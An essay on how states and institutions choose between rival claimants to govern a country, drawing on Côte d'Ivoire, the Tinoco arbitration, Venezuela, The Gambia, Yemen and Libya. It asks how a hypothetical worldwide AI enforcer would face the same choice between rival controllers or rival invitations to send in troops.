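# Many recognizing states or one AI recognizer: who decides between rival claims to authority

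## What recognizing a government means, and what an AI recognizer would have to do

A state or institution recognizes a government when it accepts that a particular group speaks and acts for another state. This usually goes unnoticed. After an election, the winner takes office and foreign embassies go on dealing with the same ministries. Recognition becomes a real decision when two groups claim the same office.

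In December 2010 two men claimed to be president of Côte d'Ivoire. After a runoff on 28 November, the electoral commission gave the former prime minister, Alassane Ouattara, 54.1 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Council then threw out the results of seven northern departments and gave the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, 51.5 percent. Gbagbo and a close ally had nominated most of the Council's members, according to Cook's *Cote d'Ivoire’s Post-Election Crisis* (2011). Both men took the oath on 4 December. The army backed Gbagbo, while the United States, the United Nations and the European Union said Ouattara had won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rival presidents each sworn in after disputed Ivory Coast election* (2010).

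Nobody had the power to decide for every state whether Ouattara or Gbagbo was president of Côte d’Ivoire, so each foreign government and institution decided for itself. On 23 December the central bank that serves eight West African countries recognized Ouattara and denied Gbagbo access to the country's funds, according to Security Council Report's chronology *Côte d’Ivoire*. France accredited Ouattara's choice of envoy, and Gbagbo's administration cancelled the French ambassador's accreditation in return. A few outside allies, including Angola and Lebanon, stayed with Gbagbo, according to a note in *Two Governments and One Legitimacy* (2012). Full-scale fighting began in March. On 11 April 2011, after UN and French troops had attacked Gbagbo's compound, forces loyal to Ouattara arrested him, as DW reported in *Gbagbo detained* (2011).

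### The state and its government

Recognizing a state means accepting that a country exists as a legal person, which is different from recognizing its government. Some 157 UN members, about 80 percent, recognize Palestine as a state, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Recognition of Palestine, the International Law of Statelessness, and International Refugee Law* (2026). The Ivorian dispute was over the government. Both camps agreed that Côte d'Ivoire existed but disagreed about who could spend its money and send its ambassadors.

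The distinction matters because debts and treaties bind the state even after the people who signed them are gone. Afghanistan shows how easily the two are confused. Four states set out to hold Afghanistan to account for the Taliban's treatment of women and girls under the UN convention on discrimination against women. Garg (2026), in *Recognition Without Release*, describes the initiative as apparently stalled, perhaps partly because of fears that engaging the Taliban would amount to recognizing them and could let them withdraw Afghanistan from the convention. Garg argues that the Taliban cannot undo Afghanistan's obligations.

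A recognizer can also reject both claimants. In September 2026 the United States refused to treat either side in Sudan's war, the army or the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, as a legitimate constitutional authority. Khartoum objected that any peace process must respect its national institutions, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

### Control of the country, or a title under its constitution

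The older test is effective control, meaning command of most of a state's territory and population. Its best-known statement comes from an arbitration over Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González. Tinoco held an election, won it by some 61,000 votes to 259, replaced the constitution of 1871, and governed until August 1919. In 1920 the restored government annulled his contracts. Britain took up the claims of a bank holding 998,000 colones in notes from his administration and an oil company with a concession from his government. William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, decided the case as sole arbitrator in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

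Britain had refused to recognize Tinoco while he ruled, but in this case it argued that his regime had been the government of Costa Rica. Costa Rica replied that his regime had not been its government, because he had broken the constitution, and that Britain was barred from claiming otherwise by its refusal to recognize him.

Taft rejected both replies. A revolution by its nature breaks the old constitution, so requiring a new government to conform to that constitution would mean that no revolution could ever found one. Taft asked instead whether the people within Tinoco's reach accepted his control and whether any opposing force claimed to govern in his place. For two years the courts had sat, Congress had legislated, and no other government had asserted power in the country. Taft treated recognition as evidence. Twenty governments had recognized Tinoco. The United States had refused because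 of how he came to power, and Britain, France and Italy had probably followed its lead. Taft gave those refusals less weight because they were based on the regime's origin and were weak evidence of whether it had control. He also found no accepted rule that held a state to its earlier refusal. He concluded that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica, which left open whether the bank and the oil company had good claims.

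The test was easy to apply to Tinoco because he had no rival government. Cases with two claimants are harder, and the law on them has changed, according to Pavlopoulos (2025) in *Identifying Governments in International Law*. Until the end of the 1980s, a claimant in effective control generally counted as the government if it was autonomous, meaning that it did not take orders from a foreign power. Since the early 1990s, control has not been enough if an autonomous rival has a claim based on the state's existing constitution. The first clear instance is Haiti between 1991 and 1994, when other states continued to treat Jean-Bertrand Aristide as president after soldiers had overthrown him. Pavlopoulos also cites Honduras after the coup of 2009, Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire, and Adama Barrow in The Gambia after the election of 2016.

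The fuller version, which Pavlopoulos (2024) sets out in *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status*, works as a sequence:

1. The group must claim to be the government. An office-holder can keep a claim alive simply by not resigning.
2. It must be autonomous. Most states denied governmental status to the Heng Samrin regime in Cambodia, which came to power under Vietnamese occupation in 1979.
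3. If a claimant that meets those conditions also has a constitutional claim, it is the government, whether or not it holds any territory.
4. If there is no such claimant, effective control decides.

The sequence assumes that each state chooses its own government and that outsiders are only trying to find out what it chose. A constitution is a choice made in advance. Lasting control by someone other than the constitutional government is indirect evidence that the country has chosen again.

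Actual cases fit this account less neatly. Under the Ivorian constitution, the Constitutional Council had the final say on presidential elections, and it had named Gbagbo the winner. Outsiders set its ruling aside because the UN Secretary-General's special representative, Choi Young-jin, had run a separate tally and certified Ouattara's victory. Cook traces Choi's mandate to Security Council resolutions that followed a request by Ivorian parties to a 2005 peace agreement. One could answer that the peace agreements had become part of the country's constitution, since Pavlopoulos allows that a pact between warring factions can do so. Even then, a foreign official's count was needed to establish which man had the constitutional claim. In May 2011, with Gbagbo under arrest, the Council reversed itself and declared Ouattara president.

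Honduras is a stranger case. President Manuel Zelaya was forced out of the country, and parliament accepted a resignation letter of disputed authenticity. Pavlopoulos finds no clear basis in the text of the constitution for calling any of this unconstitutional, yet states agreed that Zelaya was still the constitutional president. They seem to have preferred an elected government and expressed that preference in constitutional language. *A Response to Jean d'Aspremont by Brad Roth* (Roth, 2011) accepts that coups against freely elected governments have systematically come into disfavor. But *Whither Democratic Legitimism* (Roth, 2015) endorses the conclusion that democratic legitimacy is not yet a legal requirement for recognition.

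Egypt in 2013 is hard to reconcile with a rule under which a constitutional claimant keeps his status for as long as he claims it. The Egyptian army removed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi, who had not resigned. Pavlopoulos lists this among the unconstitutional changes of government that other states generally accepted, along with Libya in 2011 and Sudan in 2019. The shift since the 1990s is real, but it has exceptions, and most of the other contributors to the symposium in which the 2025 essay appeared give effective control more weight than Pavlopoulos does.

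### Does recognition make a government, or only acknowledge one?

Lawyers have two views of what recognition does. On the constitutive view, a group becomes the government because other states recognize it. On the declaratory view, whether a group is the government doesn't depend on recognition, which only acknowledges the fact. Taft's use of recognition as evidence fits the declaratory view.

Pavlopoulos asks how many recognitions the constitutive view requires. If nearly every state must agree, a country could be unable to act abroad because others withheld recognition, for whatever reason. If fewer are enough, two claimants could both qualify. One group of states could then lawfully send troops at the first claimant's invitation while another group lawfully did so at the second's. The same conflict would arise over treaties and immunities.

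The objection is a good one, but it doesn't settle who decides. An objective test has a right answer, but no official has the job of announcing it. The British government once said that international law defines the conditions for recognition, and that whether a regime fulfils them is "a matter of judgment in each particular case." Supporters of Venezuela's rival presidents, for instance, appealed to the same constitution. Two states can likewise apply the same conditions, reach opposite results, and send their troops anyway. Under the declaratory view, one of them has acted unlawfully, which matters for later claims but much less at the time.

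Pavlopoulos also accepts that general recognition is in effect conclusive proof of a claimant's status, so the two views give the same result when nearly all states agree. They give different results when states are split, and neither view provides for a judge to settle the disagreement.

A state can try to avoid judging foreign governments at all. In September 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that his country would keep or withdraw its own diplomats, and go on accepting other countries' diplomats, without judging any nation's right to keep or replace its government. This policy, known as the Estrada doctrine, rests on the view that such judgments intrude on other nations' sovereignty.

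Saying nothing about recognition works well enough when one government has replaced another, but less well when there are two claimants, because a state can accept only one ambassador from a given country. Britain stopped formally recognizing governments in 1980, but in January 2011 it still had to choose whose envoy to accept. It rejected Gbagbo's authority over the post, as did Canada, according to the notes in *Two Governments and One Legitimacy*.

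### A recognizer that enforces its own answer

The AI recognizer considered here is an AI enforcer, meaning an AI system with the force to compel compliance with a set of rules across the world. Its controller is the person or body whose orders it follows. No such system exists, so any claim about how one would handle rival governments is an inference from the law and history of recognition.

An order is contested when a rival claimant denies that the person giving it has the right to do so. An enforcer could face contested orders within a country it polices or from its own controller. If its rules forbid foreign troops to enter a country without the government's consent, and one claimant invites them while the other forbids them, the enforcer must either stop the troops at the border or let them through. If its controller is a national government that has just suffered a coup, or a council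 of governments in which two delegations claim one seat, the enforcer has to decide whom to obey before it can decide anything else.

Both acts can be done for only one claimant. Foreign states faced the same constraint in Côte d'Ivoire, but because there were many states, Paris and Luanda could act on different answers, while a single enforcer can act on only one. The Estrada doctrine would not solve this problem either, since doing nothing at the border lets the troops pass. The enforcer's designers could choose a default, such as freezing everything or obeying the last undisputed order, but any default would favor one claimant, usually the one already in possession.

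The two tests would also work differently for an AI enforcer. Taft could ask who had controlled Costa Rica in 1918 because his decision in 1923 couldn't change the answer. But an enforcer strong enough to settle the contest would create the control it was supposed to observe. The constitutional test avoids this circularity, but it requires the enforcer to decide who holds the constitutional claim. In Côte d'Ivoire, that meant choosing between the Constitutional Council's ruling and Choi's separate tally of the votes. Whether or not lawyers accepted the constitutive view, the answer to Pavlopoulos's question would in practice be close to one.

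Any system of recognition, with or without a machine in it, has five parts that its designers can vary separately:

- The test is the fact or title that makes a claimant the government. Effective control and a constitutional claim are the main candidates.
- The judges apply the test. In the Ivorian case they included foreign ministries, a regional bank and a UN certifier.
- The rule for combining judgments turns many verdicts into one. Among states there is mostly no such rule, although the UN has to settle whose delegates it seats.
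- The list of judges fixes whose verdicts count. It can itself be in dispute, since a body made up of states needs to know which states exist and who speaks for them.
- The last part is what the verdict sets in motion, which may be an ambassador's accreditation, access to a bank account, or an armed intervention. Beechert (2025), in *The Law and Politics of International Recognition*, points out that recognition has no single agreed meaning, so that it is often unclear which of these should follow. He argues that the grounds for a recognition limit what it can legitimately accomplish, and that American decisions on Libya, Venezuela and Afghanistan went beyond those limits.

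## Why states can live with split recognition

From 2019 to 2023 foreign governments disagreed about who was president of Venezuela, and most of them could act on their own view without preventing others from doing the same. Nicolás Maduro won a second six-year term in May 2018, in an election widely seen as irregular, and began it on 10 January 2019. Juan Guaidó, the new head of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president on 23 January. The United States recognized him the same day and pressed other governments to follow, according to *United States Recognizes the Opposition Government in Venezuela and Imposes Sanctions* (2019).

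### Two presidents under one constitution

Both camps relied on the same constitution. Its Article 233 passes the presidency temporarily to the head of the Assembly when the country has no elected president. Guaidó's supporters held that the 2018 election was void and the office therefore vacant. Maduro replied that he was the only president, and his defense minister called Guaidó's declaration a coup. Pavlopoulos takes this as evidence that the two camps disagreed less about the test than about who passed it. Sharing a test didn't bring them closer, because they still disagreed about whether the 2018 election counted.

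By July 2019 close to 60 states, about a third of the total, had recognized Guaidó, as the lawyers Federica Paddeu and Alonso Gurmendi reported in Opinio Juris' *Recognition of Governments* (2019). Russia, China, Iran and Cuba publicly backed Maduro. His other supporters are harder to count because most governments have stopped formally recognizing new governments, according to Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026). A state that said nothing and kept dealing with his ministries was in practice on his side. At a UN conference in Buenos Aires in March 2019, 159 states had accredited delegations, and only the United States and Chile dissociated themselves from the decision to seat Maduro's delegate. Most of the states that had recognized Guaidó evidently did not object.

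Paddeu and Gurmendi therefore looked at what the recognizing states did with envoys and buildings. The United States went furthest. It told Maduro's diplomats to leave, and they gave the keys of the Washington embassy to protesters. When the protesters refused to leave, American authorities cut off the power, raided the building and gave it to Guaidó's envoy. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, had already certified that Guaidó could control Venezuelan government accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other insured American banks. Costa Rica gave Maduro's diplomats 60 days to leave. Guaidó's envoy moved into the embassy within days, and the Costa Rican government, which had just accepted her, asked her to move out until the deadline had passed.

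Brazil accepted Guaidó's envoy as Venezuela's representative but let Maduro's diplomats stay in the country and in their building. Panama withdrew the credentials of Maduro's ambassadors, but his people kept the premises. Germany, France, Spain and Britain received Guaidó's envoys only as his personal representatives. The German foreign minister called the recognition a political decision and said Germany would not withdraw recognition from Maduro, who still controlled the country. Paddeu and Gurmendi infer that most of the recognizing states never meant to affirm that Guaidó was legally the president. If they are right, the disagreement over legal status involved far fewer than the 60 recognizing states.

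None of these acts gave Guaidó any power in Caracas. When Maduro ordered American diplomats out in January 2019, the State Department replied that a former president had no authority to do so. Maduro dropped the order a few days later, but by mid-March the United States had decided to withdraw its remaining staff, and in April Switzerland agreed to look after American interests there. The Organization of American States (OAS) voted to accept Guaidó's ambassador, Gustavo Tarre, who in July invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to visit Venezuela. The commission asked him to guarantee its entry, transport and security, which he had no means of doing.

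The split ended without any ruling on who had been right. By January 2023 Guaidó had lost his position, and Dinorah Figuera led the opposition. The United States still refused to accept Guaidó's rival as president. It now recognized the Assembly elected in 2015 as Venezuela's last democratic institution, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026). After the July 2024 election, it recognized the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González, as the winner.

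### The government after Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro and took him to the United States for trial. Within hours the Constitutional Chamber of Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal ruled this a "forced absence" rather than a vacancy. As I-CONnect's *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela After Maduro* explains, the ruling made the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, acting president and avoided the new election that a permanent vacancy should trigger.

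Foreign governments again disagreed about whom to recognize. Brazil recognized Rodríguez quickly, while Panama and Uruguay refused, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How the World has Reacted to Delcy Rodríguez’s Rule* (2026). Peru recognized González as president-elect. Spain rejected the official result of the 2024 election but said it would work with Rodríguez's administration.

The United States then reversed seven years of policy. It restored diplomatic relations on 5 March, and on 10 March it told a federal court in New York that Rodríguez was the "sole" head of state able to act for Venezuela. Michael Kozak, a State Department official, justified the decision in a letter quoted by ArcaMax, saying that recognizing her would help bring about a peaceful transition to an elected government. This reason is a prediction about what recognition will achieve, and it fits neither the effective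 control test nor the constitutional one.

Other governments moved at their own pace. Caracas cut ties with the Dominican Republic in 2024, during the dispute over Maduro's re-election, and the two countries resumed relations in August 2026, according to Semana's *Tras dos años de ruptura, Venezuela y República Dominicana reanudan sus relaciones* (2026). On 28 October, the ambassadors of the European Union, Switzerland, Egypt and Vietnam presented their credentials at the presidential palace, according to Infobae's *Venezuela recibió las cartas credenciales de los embajadores de la Unión Europea* (2026). The next day, Rodríguez promised elections but set no date, MercoPress reported in *I am the right person* (2026).

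### Recognition as a bundle of separate acts

States could take so many positions because recognition has several consequences, and a government can grant or withhold each one separately. *Recognition Rules* (Cole, Hachem and Hathaway, 2025) identifies seven rights and responsibilities that come with recognition, from the right to consent to foreign military intervention to the duty to uphold human rights and humanitarian law. It also covers who can commit the state to treaties, use its assets, receive its immunities and represent it in international bodies. A claimant without territory can enjoy several of the rights, as Guaidó did, but Tarre's trouble with the human rights commission suggests that such a claimant can do little to fulfil the duties.

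Hasar (2025), in *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention*, asks which parts of the bundle a foreign state may lawfully withhold. International law allows states to influence one another but forbids coercion in matters that each state is entitled to decide for itself, a rule the International Court of Justice stated in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Hasar therefore asks whether a recognition decision deprives a state of something it is owed. No state owes another an ambassador, a new treaty or the right to sue in its courts, so a government may refuse these to a regime it dislikes. But a state is entitled to immunity from foreign courts, to its property abroad, to its embassy buildings, and to a say over which foreign troops and diplomats are on its soil. Denying these to its rightful government is likely to be unlawful intervention.

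Hasar finds it hard to fault the European recognitions of Guaidó, which gave Guaidó encouragement and a diplomatic contact, but he does fault the United States and Costa Rica for transferring embassies. A state can also treat a claimant as the government for some purposes and not others. Britain never gave Guaidó the London embassy, yet Hasar lists it with the United States among the states that granted him control of Venezuelan financial assets, in Britain's case amid a dispute over gold at the Bank of England. The same reasoning applies to Afghanistan. Hasar considers it lawful for states to sign agreements with the Taliban while refusing to recognize them, as some do, but he doubts the legality of freezing the country's overseas assets.

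The phrase "rightful government" is the weak point. Hasar takes effective control as the general rule, under which Maduro was entitled to the embassies. Pavlopoulos's sequence puts an autonomous claimant with a constitutional claim first, so if Guaidó read Article 233 correctly, the United States gave the embassy to the right person and Brazil withheld one from him. Hasar concedes that the answer may vary with the criteria. He sorts the consequences of recognition to show where a mistake does legal harm, but someone still has to decide which recognition was mistaken.

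Hasar also makes an exception for recognition meant to incite the overthrow of a government, which can be unlawful before it has any material effect. He thinks the recognition of Libya's rebel council in July 2011 was arguably an example, since the states involved set out practical steps "for Qaddafi to go."

Whether an act is lawful is a separate question from whether it interferes with another state. Most consequences of recognition bind only the recognizing state, within its own jurisdiction. The US government can decide who occupies Venezuela's embassy in Washington, but not the one in Brasília. So even when a state can perform an act for only one claimant, other states may remain free to perform the same act for a rival.

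| Act | Exclusive? | If two states reach opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring support for a claimant | No | Both statements stand |
| Receiving a claimant's personal envoy | No | No conflict; one state can receive envoys from both sides |
| Handing over an embassy building | Yes, for each building | Each host country decides about its own |
| Releasing money from a bank account | Yes, for each account | Each country decides about accounts in its own banks |
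| Granting immunity from lawsuits | Not strictly; a court could dismiss claims against both | A claimant may be safe in one country and face a lawsuit in another |
| Casting the country's vote in an organization | Yes, in each organization | Members need one answer, but two organizations can differ |
| Joining or leaving a treaty with many members | Yes, for all members at once | They collide, since the country is either a party or not |
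| Consenting to foreign troops | Yes, for the territory concerned | They collide, possibly by force |

Venezuela provided examples of most of these. In March 2019, the Inter-American Development Bank accepted Guaidó's nominee as a governor while the UN continued to seat Maduro's delegates, and both bodies kept operating.

Judging by the table, an AI enforcer would also differ from a state in how widely its decisions applied. Only one claimant can control a given embassy or account, but today different countries can recognize different claimants. If one enforcer decided who was entitled to every embassy and account in the world, the same claimant would get them all. Its designers could avoid much of that by letting each country decide who controls the buildings and money on its territory. That wouldn't help with rival orders about troops at a border, or with rival claims to control the enforcer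 itself.

### Degrees of recognition

States can also take many positions between full acceptance and refusal. The most common is to deal with a government without recognizing it. In January 2026, a European Union spokesperson said that the EU had not recognized the legitimacy of Maduro or Rodríguez but would maintain "targeted engagement" with the Venezuelan authorities, according to BTA's *European Commission to Continue Dialogue with Venezuelan Authorities Despite Non-Recognition of Legitimacy*. A government can also break off diplomatic relations and still accept who governs the other country, as the United States did for decades with Cuba, according to the law forum Just Security.

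An institution can also put off the decision. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paused its dealings with Venezuela in March 2019 because of what the IMF (2026) called "government recognition issues." States holding most of the IMF's votes, which depend on financial shares, no longer recognized the authorities in Caracas, according to Phenomenal World (2026). These states, chiefly the United States and European countries, were a minority of the world's governments. Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, said in April 2019 that a large majority of members would have to be "actually recognizing, diplomatically" the authorities they considered legitimate.

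The pause lasted seven years. The IMF (2026) explained that it resumed dealings in April 2026 because members with more than half of the votes "recognize or deal with" Rodríguez's administration. That wording is looser than Lagarde's, since a government could count toward the majority without having recognized her. The World Bank (2026) resumed its own dealings the same day, guided by the IMF's poll rather than a separate finding.

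Recognition can also have limited effects. The American court filing of March 2026 strengthened Rodríguez's right to appoint lawyers and defend Venezuelan assets in American courts. It was neither full normalization nor a political endorsement, according to MercoPress' *U.S. formalizes before court its recognition of Delcy Rodríguez* (2026), and the United States kept up legal pressure on her circle with a draft corruption indictment. American sanctions on Rodríguez herself stayed in place until 1 April, as the Associated Press' *US lifts sanctions on Venezuela’s acting President Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) reported. In March her team still needed US Treasury clearance to take over the American subsidiaries of Citgo, Venezuela's refining company.

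Finally, a government can change its mind without announcing it. The EU said in January that it didn't intend to recognize Rodríguez as interim president, but in October its ambassador presented credentials in Caracas, which treats her as head of state for at least that purpose. Uruguay's wording has shifted more subtly. In January its foreign minister said the country did not recognize her. In November President Yamandú Orsi said he could not recognize the government as democratic without a roadmap and free elections, according to The Rio Times' *Uruguay Asks Venezuela for Free Elections* (2026). The later statement leaves room to accept that she governs.

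The United States is a hard case for this kind of flexibility because the president's decision binds the whole government. The Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that only the president can recognize foreign governments. But in *Recognition, between Domestic and International Law*, Anderson (2025) shows that Congress, the courts and presidents themselves have often separated the consequences of recognition from the decision to recognize. After President Carter stopped recognizing the government in Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept American laws applying to Taiwan as they had before.

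The courts' approach goes back to the Civil War. The Confederate state governments had been unlawful, but people had married, traded and inherited under them. The Supreme Court upheld those governments' acts when they were "necessary to peace and good order among citizens" and did not further the rebellion or defeat citizens' just rights. Lower courts later applied the same standard to private and local matters under foreign regimes that the United States did not recognize. Such regimes have also taken part in American lawsuits through their state agencies, or through people to whom they assigned their claims.

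US presidents have sometimes separated recognition from the powers that usually come with it. In 1989 the first Bush administration recognized the exiled Endara government of Panama but declined to rely on that government's consent to justify its invasion. In 2022 the Biden administration recognized no government of Afghanistan, yet it empowered two former Afghan officials to move central bank assets into a private trust. It used a 1941 law that protects banks from liability when they follow the instructions of whoever the State Department certifies as a state's representative. Pompeo's certification of Guaidó in 2019 took the same form.

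These devices soften a president's choice without overturning it. Some courts use international law to decide for themselves what counts as a foreign state entitled to immunity, but Anderson notes that none has yet reached a result that contradicts the president's recognition policy. Anderson sees no other American institution that could stop a president determined to recognize a government in breach of international law.

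### Who pays for the disagreement

States can live with split recognition more easily than the people who have to deal with those states. Cole and colleagues argue that inconsistent recognition threatens to undermine international law, and they would let a UN committee decide between rival claims. Jorge Barrera-Rojas, in the Washington and Lee Law Review Online (2026), calls that proposal a mistake.

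Venezuela's creditors include Russia and China, holders of defaulted bonds, and companies whose property the government expropriated. Many have pursued claims in several countries, according to the legal site Lawfare. During the split, Maduro's government might have ignored a settlement with Guaidó's representatives, and an American court might have rejected one with Maduro's. One creditor, Crystallex, was trying to seize assets of PDVSA, the state oil company. According to Wolters Kluwer's *New Developments in Proceedings Involving Venezuela*, an American court accepted that Guaidó's government could speak for Venezuela. But the court also saw reason to believe that he had no meaningful control over the country or PDVSA, so his recognition did not affect the seizure.

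Treaty partners faced a similar problem. Guaidó's interim presidency ratified the American Convention on Human Rights in 2019, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights later gave that ratification full legal effect, according to Opinio Juris' *Venezuela Beyond the Use of Force and Maduro's Immunity* (2026). But Maduro, whose government had not ratified the convention, controlled the police and prisons. At the World Trade Organization, Venezuela had requested consultations in December 2018, alleging that American sanctions broke trade rules. After recognizing Guaidó, the United States refused to take part on the ground that Maduro's government could not represent Venezuela. This held up the complaint, and a meeting planned for March 2019 was called off "until further notice."

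Split recognition also hurt ordinary Venezuelans. Their consulates in Colombia were empty in July 2019 because Maduro had recalled his staff and Colombia had not let Guaidó's envoy into the premises. Venezuela had about $4.9 billion in reserves at the IMF when the Fund resumed dealings with it in April 2026. How much people in Venezuela would have gained from earlier access depends on what Maduro's government would have done with the money.

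The end of a split can also do harm. Three Americans whom Maduro's government had imprisoned sued Rodríguez and other officials in Florida in 2025, alleging torture. On 14 July 2026 the judge approved $314 million in damages, in a ruling that did not cover Rodríguez. Six days later the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the claims against her because the State Department had recognized her as head of state in March (Briceño, 2026, *Why the Trump administration wants to grant immunity to Venezuelan acting President*). The Justice Department did not contest the allegations. Her immunity as head of state would last only while she holds office, so the three could sue her again afterwards, though not over anything that counts as an official act.

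## When recognition brings force or decides who survives

Recognition matters more when it determines who may bring in a foreign army than when it determines who controls an embassy. International law generally forbids a state to use force on another state's territory, but a government may ask foreign troops to come, which lawyers call intervention by invitation. Only the government can give this permission, so a state that recognizes a claimant as the government can gain a legal argument for fighting on that claimant's side.

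The rule against intervention favors whoever counts as the government. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which Hasar quotes, forbids states to assist or finance armed activity meant to overthrow another state's government, or to interfere in civil strife there. A foreign state that bombs rebels at a government's request therefore has a legal defense that it would lack if it bombed the government at the rebels' request. Some lawyers argue that nobody can give valid consent once a civil war has put control of the country in doubt, but foreign governments have often accepted such invitations anyway. Recognition can also increase the amount of help, and *High Stakes and Low Bars* (Landau-Wells 2018) cites the historian Odd Arne Westad's observation that it lets a backer move from secret aid to open aid, which can be much larger.

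A state that still recognizes an overthrown leader can cite his consent as grounds for keeping troops in his country. Niger's army overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, and the junta told France to withdraw its troops and its ambassador. France replied that its troops were there with the consent of the legitimate authorities, whom it still recognized. Hasar sees this as a likely case of unlawful intervention. France gave way and had withdrawn its troops by the end of the year. Until then, its soldiers were in much the same position as an AI enforcer with two rival controllers, since they could not obey both Bazoum and the junta. They had the option of going home, though, which an enforcer responsible for the whole world would not have.

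### The Gambia and Yemen

Two men claimed to be president of The Gambia for two days in January 2017. Adama Barrow had won the election of December 2016, but the incumbent, Yahya Jammeh, controlled the country and refused to leave. On 19 January Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The UN, the African Union and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) recognized him in a joint statement. The same day, the Security Council endorsed it and troops from ECOWAS countries, led by Senegal, entered The Gambia. On 21 January Jammeh agreed to step down.

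Almost everyone approved of the result, but Drummond (2017) explains in *Rival governments and the authority to represent the State* that its legal basis was weak. The Security Council had not authorized force. To secure Russia's support, the drafters of its resolution had removed the phrase "all necessary measures", the usual wording for such an authorization. Nobody had attacked an ECOWAS member, so self-defense did not apply, and international law does not let states invade a country to install the winner of an election. The only remaining basis was the consent of Barrow, who had never governed any part of The Gambia.

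Whether Barrow's consent counted depends on the test. If the test is effective control, he had no authority to invite foreign troops and the intervention was unlawful. Under the sequence that Pavlopoulos proposes, he had the constitutional claim and could consent from the day he took office. Hasar keeps the control test but accepts that recognition by the international community as a whole may make up for a lack of control in a particular case. On that view, the same intervention might have been unlawful if half the world's states had continued to recognize Jammeh. Drummond raises the possibility that international law has no rule about who may represent a state and simply accepts governments as facts. In that case Barrow was, if anything, less of a president than Jammeh, because he lacked control of the country.

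The agreement also mattered in practice. No outside power was ready to fight for Jammeh, so there was no one he could invite to intervene. Drummond credits the joint effort with preventing a civil war.

Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, had similarly broad recognition, but it did not keep the war short. The Houthis, a movement from northern Yemen, took the capital, Sana'a, in September 2014. Hadi resigned in January 2015, escaped to the southern port of Aden a month later, and withdrew his resignation. In March, with Houthi forces closing in on Aden, he asked the neighboring Gulf states to intervene. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing on 26 March. In April the Security Council affirmed Hadi's legitimacy and imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis, with only Russia abstaining. The Council did not authorize the coalition's campaign, which continued to rely on Hadi's invitation.

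Pavlopoulos attributes Hadi's status to his continued claim to be president. As long as he maintained that claim, other states did not regard Houthi rule as having replaced Yemen's constitution. Few governments challenged the claim, although Hadi had resigned once and the last extension of his term had arguably run out in February 2015. Iran accepted a Houthi ambassador in 2019, but most other states continued to deal with Hadi. Yet the Houthis still held Sana'a when he handed his powers to a council in April 2022, and by then the war had killed hundreds of thousands of people, many through hunger and disease.

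Near-unanimity gave the coalition a legal ground for entering the war, but it did not limit how long the war lasted or how the coalition fought it. Hadi could in principle have ended the campaign by withdrawing his consent, but he spent much of the war in Riyadh as the guest of the government leading the bombing. Pavlopoulos requires a claimant to be autonomous when it makes its claim, and the Yemen case suggests that a long intervention can erode that autonomy.

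### Libya's rival invitations

In Libya, both camps found foreign backers with armies. Two parliaments had competed since 2014, one in Tripoli and the other, the House of Representatives, in the eastern city of Tobruk. In December 2015, members of both signed a UN-brokered agreement that created a Government of National Accord (GNA) under Fayez al-Sarraj. The English Court of Appeal described the agreement in *Mahmoud v Breish and Hussein* (2020) as "in essence a new constitutional settlement."

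Foreign recognition of Libya's Government of National Accord (GNA) came before Libyan consent. *Relapsing into deadlock* (Fernández-Molina, 2023) reports that the UN, the European Union, the Arab League and the African Union pledged their support before the Libyans had signed the agreement creating the government. Western governments wanted a lawful partner to help fight the Islamic State and curb migration to Italy. But *Recent Practice in Recognition of Governments* (Chalvantzis, 2021) recounts that the House of Representatives rejected Sarraj's cabinet and never endorsed his government, and that a court in the east ruled the GNA unconstitutional. Sarraj's government arrived in Tripoli by sea in March 2016 and needed local armed groups to gain control of the city. By 2019, diplomats working on Libya widely conceded to Fernández-Molina that his government had been a fiction that foreign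 governments felt obliged to go along with.

Meanwhile Khalifa Haftar, the commander appointed by the House, was taking over the east and south. Foreign governments that recognized the GNA began inviting him to summits on equal terms with Sarraj. Because he did not claim to be a government, they could say this broke no agreement about recognition. Fernández-Molina thinks the attention helped entrench him.

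In April 2019 Haftar attacked Tripoli. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had long supported him, and Russia now helped him through the Wagner Group, a private military company. The GNA signed a security agreement with Turkey in November and asked it for military support in December. Turkey's parliament approved a deployment in January 2020, and by June the GNA's forces had driven Haftar's back from the capital. In July the House of Representatives publicly invited Egypt to send its army, and Egypt's parliament authorized a deployment abroad. Two bodies whose powers rested on the same Libyan agreement had now invited foreign armies in on opposite sides of the war, which was close to the clash of rival invitations that Pavlopoulos warned of.

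The GNA had the wider recognition, but its right to make the deal with Turkey was doubtful. Chalvantzis notes that the 2015 agreement allowed its leadership to conclude international agreements only if the House endorsed them. The House could therefore contest the Turkish deal under the same agreement that had given the GNA its legal claim to govern. Chalvantzis concludes that, as of November 2020, neither side could conclusively count as Libya's lawful government. An invitation from either side also could not cancel the UN arms embargo, in force since 2011.

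Recognition also affected how the UN classified the fighting. Its human rights office treated the war between Haftar's forces and the GNA as internal to Libya, even when the GNA's foreign allies took part. Alleged air strikes by foreign states on Haftar's behalf could amount to a separate international conflict between those states and the GNA. The rules governing a foreign air strike could therefore depend on which Libyan side it supported.

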